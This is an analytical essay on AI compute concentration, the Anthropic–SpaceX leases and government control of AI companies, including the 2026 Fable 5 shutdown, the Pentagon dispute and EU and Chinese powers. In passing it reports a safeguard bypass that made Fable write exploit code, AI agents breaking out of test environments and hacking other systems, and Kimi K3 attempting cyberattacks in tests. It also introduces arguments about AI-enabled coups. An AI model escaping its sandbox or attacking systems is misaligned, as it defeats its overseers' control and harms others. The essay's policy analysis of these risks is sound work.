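The index treats Google, Microsoft and the other owners as independent rivals, but most of them depend on Nvidia for chips. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents, about 65% of the world total, and Google's TPUs made up almost 20%. An index of chip designers instead of chip owners would therefore exceed 4,500. Nearly all the designers also rely on TSMC to make their chips.

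Companies in this industry also invest in one another. Amazon, for example, sells its own AI models but has committed $50 billion to OpenAI, so it would recover part of its loss if customers left it for OpenAI. That gives it less reason to compete hard. A modified concentration index accounts for such holdings, but calculating it requires knowing the size of each stake and the influence it carries.

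Under long-term contracts, one company can own chips that another uses for years. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI rents most of its compute this way, so it keeps the same chips for several years. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly a fifth of the compute the table lists for Amazon. Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, counts as xAI's even though Anthropic has rented the whole site.

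During such a contract, the owner can't lawfully give the chips to someone else, so it controls less compute than its share suggests. The contracts also leave fewer chips for other buyers, so a new developer might find several cloud companies willing in principle to sell to it but none with a large cluster free.

Some data centres have more than one owner. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, outside investors own part of Colossus 2, and Meta will share ownership of Hyperion, a data centre it is building. Epoch AI assigns such sites to the technology company because it wants to show who controls the compute, but investors and lenders may have a say if the company misses its payments.

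## Whether owning compute gives companies power over society

Power over people is the ability to get them to act against their wishes, or to decide what options they have. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed the first part of this definition in 1957. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added something like the second in 1962, pointing out that someone who controls which choices come up may never have to give an order.

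A company can be rich or have a large market share without having much power. A rich company can buy what others want to sell, but this doesn't force anyone to act against their wishes. A supplier with 70% of a market has little power if its customers can easily switch to another supplier next month. ASML, by contrast, has a lot of power because chipmakers can't buy EUV machines anywhere else.

The argument that compute gives companies power has three premises:

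1. Leading AI needs large amounts of compute, which is scarce.
2. A few companies own most of the compute and can withhold it.
3. Anyone they refuse cannot find a substitute in time.

If all three are true, the owners can set terms for AI developers, business customers and governments. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023), written for the AI Now Institute, a research group, made an early version of this case. It argued that concentrated compute increases the political as well as the economic power of companies that already dominate the technology industry.

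### When refusing a customer is cheap

The need for compute has already changed how AI developers organise themselves. Vipra and Myers West attribute OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit to a for-profit partnership partly to its demand for compute, which also led to Microsoft's $10 billion investment. Microsoft did not force OpenAI to take the money, but OpenAI's need for compute limited its options, because it could not have stayed at the frontier without a rich backer.

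Scarcity also determines whether an owner can afford to withhold compute. A one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year whether or not anyone uses it, so leaving it idle wastes about $160 million a week. When chips are plentiful, an owner that turns away a large customer may bear that loss for months, but during a shortage it can rent the machines to another customer almost at once. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 that if Anthropic left, its capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026).

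The first two premises are therefore true of frontier developers during the 2026 shortage, but they would be much weaker if supply caught up with demand.

### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to AI developers, invest in them and sell competing models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in the staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025), the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion and received consultation, control and exclusivity rights that varied by deal.

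The staff worried that these deals could leave other developers short of compute and engineers. According to Tech Monitor, they also thought that contracts and technical barriers could make it hard for a developer to switch cloud providers, and that a cloud company could learn a rival's trade secrets. But they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and most of their data ended in September 2024. The law firm Troutman wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that it was unclear how much the report would matter under the Trump administration.

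Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show that it made 47% of its sales through Amazon and Google in 2025, up from 11% in 2023, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales. They also collect many customers' payments and can see Anthropic's prices and contract terms. Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to compute, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The warning is good evidence that the cloud companies could do this but weak evidence that they will, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents.

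Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic give them little formal control. Strategic partners' shares carry no votes except where the law requires them, while a single share held for the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Amazon and Google therefore get most of their influence from selling compute to Anthropic and bringing it customers.

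Anthropic has also spread its orders among several suppliers. The newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the filing, reports that the company has agreed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion regardless of how much it uses. It may spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX and up to $86 billion with two smaller cloud companies. These deals could total about $459 billion, and the largest supplier would receive about 26% of that. Losing one supplier would hurt Anthropic badly but probably not destroy it, while a start-up with one small cluster has no such protection.

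### Anthropic as Musk's tenant

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, the same month that its chief executive, Elon Musk, called Anthropic "evil". Three months later he leased Anthropic the Colossus 1 data centre (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). An analyst quoted in that article estimated that xAI's Grok models earned less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. SpaceX had also struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). It therefore had chips it could not use well, while Anthropic needed more compute to serve its users.

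The original price of up to $15 billion a year was soon out of date. The table shows how the terms changed, based on Cape Fear Advisors' comparison of the two companies' filings.

| Term | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if the contracts run to the end | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest date for either side to give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
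| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

Under the June terms, Anthropic would pay for about 325,000 GPUs at roughly $5.30 per GPU-hour. Some of those chips are faster than an H100, so the price per H100-equivalent hour is lower. Even so, Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium over the usual price, as urgent buyers often do in a shortage.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argues that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel its contracts with Anthropic and offer them again at two to three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Anthropic could not build a replacement in time, since the notice period is three months and OpenAI's first buildings at Abilene took 13 months.

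But Anthropic could not pay that much out of its income for long. Twice the October price would be $6.2 billion a month, while its revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could pay from those reserves for a while. It might also give up some of the machines and limit its customers' use.

SpaceX depends on its tenants too. Anthropic provided about 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. Kowalski (2026) reports in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* that Google pays another $920 million a month and can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. Together the two tenants provide more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI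 compute to Anthropic and Google*.

Musk replied to Palihapitiya that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX's income will fall if compute becomes cheap. In November 2026 an online account of a meeting with analysts suggested that Anthropic would not keep the contracts beyond mid-2027. According to IT之家's *马斯克回应 Anthropic“提前终止 SpaceX 算力租赁合作* (2026), the account was second-hand and Anthropic may have been answering a hypothetical question. Musk said he would gladly take the compute back but expected the opposite to happen.

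So far this is ordinary bargaining between two large companies, and the notice clause favours whichever has better alternatives at the time. But Musk has also claimed a different kind of power, writing that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". It is unclear whether the contract contains such a condition. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm.

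Musk may not need the condition. Once the fixed periods end in early 2027, SpaceX can end the deal on 90 days' notice for any reason, including a disagreement over politics or safety. He has said he would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026), but that is only a promise. If he used the clause this way, the head of a rival company would be deciding how much AI Anthropic's customers could use. This is the best current example of compute giving someone power over more than price.

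### Owning compute and having the best model

Owning compute doesn't guarantee a good model. SpaceX has the largest single data centre but earns more from renting out machines than from Grok. Meta owned more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI used in total, but in May 2026 was still trying to catch up with the frontier, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic rents most of its compute, yet thezvi judged in October that its Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available.

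A compute owner can decide who trains and runs large models, and a developer decides what a model will refuse to do, who may use it and what it costs. Google does both and also sells cloud services to its rivals. It could favour its own models, which SpaceX has less reason to do because its model is weak. The argument that owning compute gives a company power therefore applies more strongly to Google than to SpaceX.

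Competition among models has been fierce. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026 and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Morningstar's data show that the price of processing text has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the closed ones. A developer that treated its customers badly would probably lose many of them.

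Open-weight models still need chips, so they reduce the power of developers more than the power of compute owners. During 2026 the price of using a model fell while the price of renting a GPU rose. If that continued, users would get cheaper AI and more of the industry's profit would go to the companies that own the chips.

Customers can also move some work more easily than other work. On the developer platform Vercel, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Many customers apparently use cheap models for routine tasks and pay for the best models for hard ones. So the third premise is false for routine work. It is more plausible for work that needs a frontier model, although even then customers can choose among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

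Large customers also have power. Reuters reported that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that many of its biggest customers have no long-term contract. Those customers can leave more easily than Anthropic can leave its cloud suppliers.

### Researchers, public services and elections

University researchers have lost more options than business customers have. By 2023, the largest university model used about 1% as much compute as the largest industry model, according to Vipra and Myers West. Most universities can no longer afford to train frontier models, even though no company ordered them to stop.

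Hardware can also influence which ideas researchers pursue. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines. Vipra and Myers West argue that cloud companies have a reason to favour methods that need huge data centres, since they have already paid for the data centres. This is a subtle form of power, and its extent is hard to measure. Large models also became popular because they worked better, so the companies' interests explain only part of the trend.

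Public services can become dependent on a supplier, as businesses can. A narrow service such as Portugal's government chatbot could switch to a small open model. A ministry whose staff rely on a frontier model for difficult work would find switching harder, and its supplier would have more influence over prices and terms. Until the supplier uses that influence, the dependence is a risk but doesn't prove that the supplier has power.

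AI companies' influence over governments comes mostly from sources other than owning compute. States give data centres tax breaks because the companies can build elsewhere, and carmakers have won tax breaks the same way without owning scarce compute. Lobbying depends mainly on money and expertise. Anthropic, for instance, has pitched a draft bill that would let the government intervene in narrowly defined cases, while Democrats in Congress plan to pursue independent testing and corporate liability, according to International Business Times.

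The industry also can't count on winning elections. Its campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterms, while groups that favour safety rules did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. Texas, where OpenAI and others are building some of the largest sites, elected a governor who had called for a pause in approving new data centres. These results count against the idea that AI companies can choose their own regulators, though legislators may still listen to donors.

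Limits on data centre construction could also help some of these companies. Palihapitiya's prediction depends on Democratic governors ending tax breaks and slowing new construction, which would make existing data centres more valuable. A government that restricted new sites to weaken the industry would give companies that already own compute more power over everyone who rents it.

### Rules for compute owners

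One remedy is a rule against discrimination, which would stop owners from withholding compute unfairly. A cloud company would have to offer similar customers the same prices and place in the queue, and treat its own AI laboratory like any other customer. Musk has promised something similar, comparing SpaceX's compute business to its launches of competitors' satellites "with fair terms and pricing". A law would make such a promise enforceable.

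It is hard to decide which customers are similar. Anthropic's ten-year commitment helps a supplier finance a new building, while a start-up that wants 1,000 GPUs for a month does not. Even under fair rules, somebody has to wait during a shortage. A cloud company must also be able to refuse a customer who plans a cyberattack, but an owner could use such an exception against a competitor, as Musk's condition about harming humanity shows.

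Separating cloud businesses from model businesses would remove cloud providers' reason to favour their own models. Congress did something similar in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves. Google would have to sell either its cloud or its AI laboratory, and Amazon might have to give up its own models and its stake in Anthropic.

Separating cloud companies from AI laboratories could, however, reduce competition between models. Google funds its AI research partly from its other businesses, and its laboratory might fall behind without that money and easy access to Google's chips. Even a cloud company with no model of its own could charge very high prices in a shortage, and SpaceX would have almost as much power over Anthropic if it had never built Grok.

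The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which also wants public data centres, would apply tools from American utility law to AI. These include rules against discrimination and the separation of businesses. In its full form, utility regulation also controls prices. A regulator usually calculates how much a company may earn in a year like this:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + allowed return × value of the assets

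Suppose a regulator applies this to a new one-gigawatt site that cost $38 billion, including $24 billion for servers and networking. It spreads the cost of that equipment over six years and the rest over 20, and allows a return of 8%. With running costs of $0.9 billion, the regulator would let the site earn about $8.6 billion in its first year. If the site has 900,000 H100-equivalents and sells 70% of the hours, the price is about $1.57 per chip-hour.

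But if the equipment lasts only three years, the allowed revenue rises to $12.6 billion and the price to about $2.29. The regulator would have to choose a lifespan in advance. Regulators of power lines and water pipes have less trouble with this because their assets last for decades and change slowly. If the regulator set the price too low, companies would build fewer data centres and the shortage would last longer, while too high a price would mean the rule achieved little.

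Utility regulation also works best where one company owns the only network, as with a local electricity grid. Ownership of AI compute is only moderately concentrated, so the case for price control is weaker than the case for rules against discrimination. The case for price control would become stronger if the shortage lasted many years or the largest owners merged.

A public alternative would address the third premise by giving another source of compute to people whom the companies refuse. It would help universities most. The public machines built so far are much too small to affect what Anthropic or OpenAI pays for compute.

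Public money can also strengthen the companies it is meant to compete with, which is part of what Davies and Vipra call value capture. The original NAIRR proposal, for instance, would have amounted to one or a few contracts with big cloud companies, according to Vipra and Myers West. Officials would also have to decide who could use a public cloud large enough to compete with Amazon's, and they could refuse a customer for political reasons, just as Musk could.

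## How governments control AI companies they do not own

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours, although it owned neither the company nor its chips. Elon Musk, whose data centres Anthropic uses, would have to give the company 90 days' notice before taking them back.

A government controls a company it does not own when it can permit, forbid, command or redirect what the company does. It might permit a data centre by approving a grid connection, forbid a sale by refusing an export licence, or command a developer to hand over test results. Redirecting is the strongest form of control because it puts the company's machines or models to a use the company did not choose.

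### Why compute makes control easier

Frontier AI is easier to control than ordinary software, which anyone can copy and send abroad, because it depends on data centres that cannot move. The owner of a site needs planning permission, a grid connection and, if the site burns gas, an air permit. Officials can hold up any of these, and a year's delay can cost the owner of a large site billions of dollars.

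Officials also have few companies to deal with, since seven owned nearly 80% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

The leading developers also keep their best models on machines that they own or rent. Someone who uses Claude sends a request and receives an answer, but never holds a copy of the model. Anthropic can therefore withdraw a model from every user at once, and so can a government that can give Anthropic orders. If customers had run their own copies, nobody could have recalled them in June.

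### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to vetted partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, which is Anthropic's investor, supplier and rival, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Amazon's report reached the government.

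| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requires a licence before any foreign person can use either model; Anthropic switches both off worldwide |
| June 26 | Lutnick exempts "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos only |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

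The licence requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass could turn Fable into a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw it. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the order did not keep any new capability from attackers. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the result,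 but the government has not published evidence to the contrary.

The legal theory was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in Lutnick's letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Export regulations let the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

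Both grounds hold only if a model is a controlled item and letting a foreigner use it over the internet counts as an export. Earlier rules had covered only a model's weights, which stay on the developer's servers when customers use the model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked this power.

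Rozenshtein finds the theory plausible for particular outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, but doubts that it covers all foreign use. The second ground is especially hard to apply to users in Canada or France. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department lifted the order after 18 days, so the courts had little time to test it.

Negotiation ended the shutdown. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, so the government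 gained some public compute without buying chips.

Allied governments learned of the shutdown days before a G7 summit in France. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman: "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe." The EU had been preparing to join an American-led alliance on chip and mineral supplies. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to frontier models critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

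Many Europeans spoke of an American "kill switch". IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues instead that US officials wanted to deal with a safety problem and export control was the only tool they had. Americans lost the models too, which supports this reading. But a European hospital or bank would be just as dependent on the US whatever the officials' motive.

### Testing before release

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order that describes government testing of new models as voluntary. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had set the limit at 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The director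 of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify.

The government next asked OpenAI to limit a release. On June 26 the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, although it had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

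The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system. The government says they do not. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, and Sacks said the order was meant only for models that bring a real jump in hacking ability. Just Security, a legal journal, adds that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence without an act of Congress.

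In an ordinary licensing system, a company must ask for permission, an official can refuse, and the company is penalised if it goes ahead without approval. OpenAI asked and waited nearly two weeks. No law punishes a developer that skips the review, so the government is right on paper that the review is not a licence. But the Commerce Department had just shown that it could shut down a released model by letter, and industry executives consider skipping the testing risky, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the process therefore works much like a licence.

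Officials finished the detailed framework on July 31 and have kept it secret. When the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). People who have discussed the framework with officials say it exempts American open-weight models and may not cover SpaceX or Meta.

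Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that testing before release is reasonable but wants published thresholds, fixed deadlines and someone to hold accountable. She points out that export rules for encryption have long specified which key lengths need a licence, while the government's AI testing methods stay classified. A similar rule for AI could list the hacking abilities that trigger a review.

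Critics on the left and right both fear that a government could use its power over AI companies for political ends. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives his own party, but not the other, early access to a new model before an election. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government which controls a company's route to revenue can demand more and more in return, eventually including political changes to the model. Neither has evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it had.

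Congress has not checked this power so far. That may change in January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House.

The administration has also asked companies for promises. At the White House on September 29, several large technology companies signed an accord on internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord has no means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On December 3, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on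 Thursday*. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies, which gives them another reason to keep such promises.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in court with the government when the June letter arrived. The Defense Department had used Claude since March 2025 and later asked to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The department thought these two restrictions were unnecessary because laws and military policy already cover such uses.

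On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, noting that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable.

Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth wrote that no military contractor could do any business with the company, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, so his order, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from most of its compute. The formal decisions in March only removed Claude from the Pentagon's own systems within 180 days and stopped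 contractors from using it in defence work.

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and courts ruled against him on one and for him on the other. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the first law, which applies only when an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. She also found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

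Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreign suppliers into one that covers every contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Anthropic seems right about the court's reasoning, since nearly every commercial model refuses some requests. The government opposed a rehearing on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned similar rulings three times since 2018.

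The courts have only partly checked the government's power. An injunction in the spring let other agencies keep using Claude, but Anthropic remains shut out of defence work and says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars. The Pentagon did not get Claude on its own terms. It could manage without Claude because OpenAI and xAI had accepted its demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. When several companies sell similar models, one company's refusal does little to stop a government from getting that capability.

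### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act would let a president redirect a company's work, which goes further than punishing it. The government can require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it before other customers' orders. It can allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, though it must meet stricter conditions to control the civilian market. It can also demand information. In 2020 President Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report their largest training runs and safety tests, a requirement that Trump dropped in 2025.

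A priority order for computing time would probably be the easiest use of the Defense Production Act to defend, because cloud companies already sell computing time. A tenth of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would be enough to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about three months. The government would have to pay for the computing time, but the act protects a supplier from damages if it breaks other contracts to fill the order.

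It is much less clear whether a president could demand an unrestricted version of Claude. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that Claude without the two restrictions is a different product. The government could reply that it wants the same model under a different contract. That reply would be weaker if Anthropic had to retrain the model, and the company might also argue that forced retraining violates its right to free speech.

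No court has settled these questions. Congress must renew most of the act every few years and could answer them then, but it has not yet done so for AI.

### European and Chinese powers

The European Union's AI Act publicly defines officials' powers over AI developers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a developer to fix a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's current revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

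The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Grok 4 used about 50 times that number. Developers can work out in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold, and they can challenge the Commission's decisions and fines in the EU's courts.

These checks look stronger on paper than the American ones, but they have hardly been tested. In December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission's reach is also narrower, because it can keep a model out of Europe but cannot redirect data centres in the United States.

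China's government can do almost everything on the list. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. According to the James Madison Institute, this registration became a licence in practice, which lets the state block products and restrict what they tell users.

The Communist Party also has committees inside large private companies, and the state holds small stakes in some of them. Much of its influence needs no formal order. In 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. More recently, officials have steered AI companies away from Nvidia chips that the companies wanted to buy.

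In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, or technology that is already public. The draft is less strict on such access than Lutnick's letter, which treated it as an export.

The draft gives companies published criteria, but they do not bind the party. Chinese courts answer to the party and the legislature does not oppose it, so a company that displeases the leadership has no independent body to appeal to.

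### What limits state power

Governments depend on the companies for much of what they know about AI, and a government that knows too little may approve a dangerous model or ban a harmless one. In June, Amazon's researchers, not officials, found the way past Fable's safeguards. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the White House had not hired the experts it needed and called its approvals "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The Commerce Department has a testing centre, but Anthropic has promised to send its own engineers to work beside government testers.

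Companies can also threaten to leave. This works well against individual American states but less well against the federal government. Anthropic could move its headquarters, but most of its compute would stay behind, and sending a model's weights abroad might need a licence. A new site overseas would still need American chips, which export rules cover. In Europe, a company is more likely to threaten regulators with withholding its newest model from their citizens.

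Open-weight models are harder to control, because a government cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and American export controls cannot restrict them. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in joint British and American tests. The White House framework reportedly exempts American open-weight models, although review before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw.

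Compute still gives governments some control over open-weight models. Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips, so most people who use it will rent it from a cloud company. Officials can order that company to stop offering the model or to screen its customers. They have much less power over a criminal group or a foreign state that has its own chips.

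## Whether AI could let a small group rule without wide cooperation

A government that gives an AI company an order still relies on many people to carry it out. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to enforce their decisions, officials to run the state, and workers and taxpayers to pay for it. Any of them can refuse, and if enough do, the ruler has to give way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces.

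If AI could do the work of the people rulers depend on, whoever controlled enough of it might no longer need those people's consent. Some writers fear that a small group would use AI to seize power. Others expect states and companies to neglect people who no longer bring in money, and some think people could lose influence gradually without anyone planning it. Each argument depends on how much work AI can do, and compute limits that.

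### How many AI workers a data centre can run

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares the tokens that a company's chips can produce with the tokens a model needs to do a person's work. In 2025 OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models. Epoch AI estimates that they produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, or 40 million per H100-equivalent. On software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. These figures give the number of AI workers that can run at the same time:

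AI workers = H100-equivalents × tokens per H100-equivalent per day ÷ (tokens per hour of human work × 24)

A one-gigawatt site with 900,000 H100-equivalents would produce about 36 trillion tokens a day. That is enough to run 1.5 million AI workers around the clock if an hour's work takes 1 million tokens, or 15 million if it takes 100,000. Each would do as much in a day as three people on eight-hour shifts. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The calculation assumes that the owner uses every chip to run models, that the AI workers keep pace with people, and that they do only tasks the model can already do.

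The result depends heavily on the length of the documents the AI workers handle. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how fast Nvidia's newest chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. All the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute, or about 8 million H100-equivalents. Together they could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request were short, but only 500 million if each request contained 128,000 tokens, as when a model works through a long file.

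| Basis of the estimate | Tokens per H100-equivalent per day | AI workers on a one-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in 2025 | 40 million | 1.5–15 million |
| Kimi K2.6, short requests | About 220 million | 8–80 million |
| Kimi K2.6, very long requests | About 5 million | 200,000–2 million |
| One worker needs as much computing as a human brain | Not used | About 200,000 |

The rows for Kimi K2.6 assume that it needs as many tokens per hour of work as GPT-5 does. Officials and military planners work with long files and must remember earlier decisions, so the lower figures are probably closer to what a group would get if it tried to replace a government's staff. Hundreds of thousands of workers would still be a large administration.

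The number will grow as chips improve and companies buy more of them. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. In a compute forecast for the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expected a leading company to run about 1 million copies of a superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Each copy would think 50 times as fast as a person, so together they would be equivalent to 50 million workers at human speed. They would use only 6% of the company's compute, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. The forecast depends on large gains in efficiency and on specialised chips.

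### Seizing power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove one of the main obstacles to a coup. Their argument has four premises:

1. A group that wants to seize power has needed many helpers, who can refuse or expose the plan.
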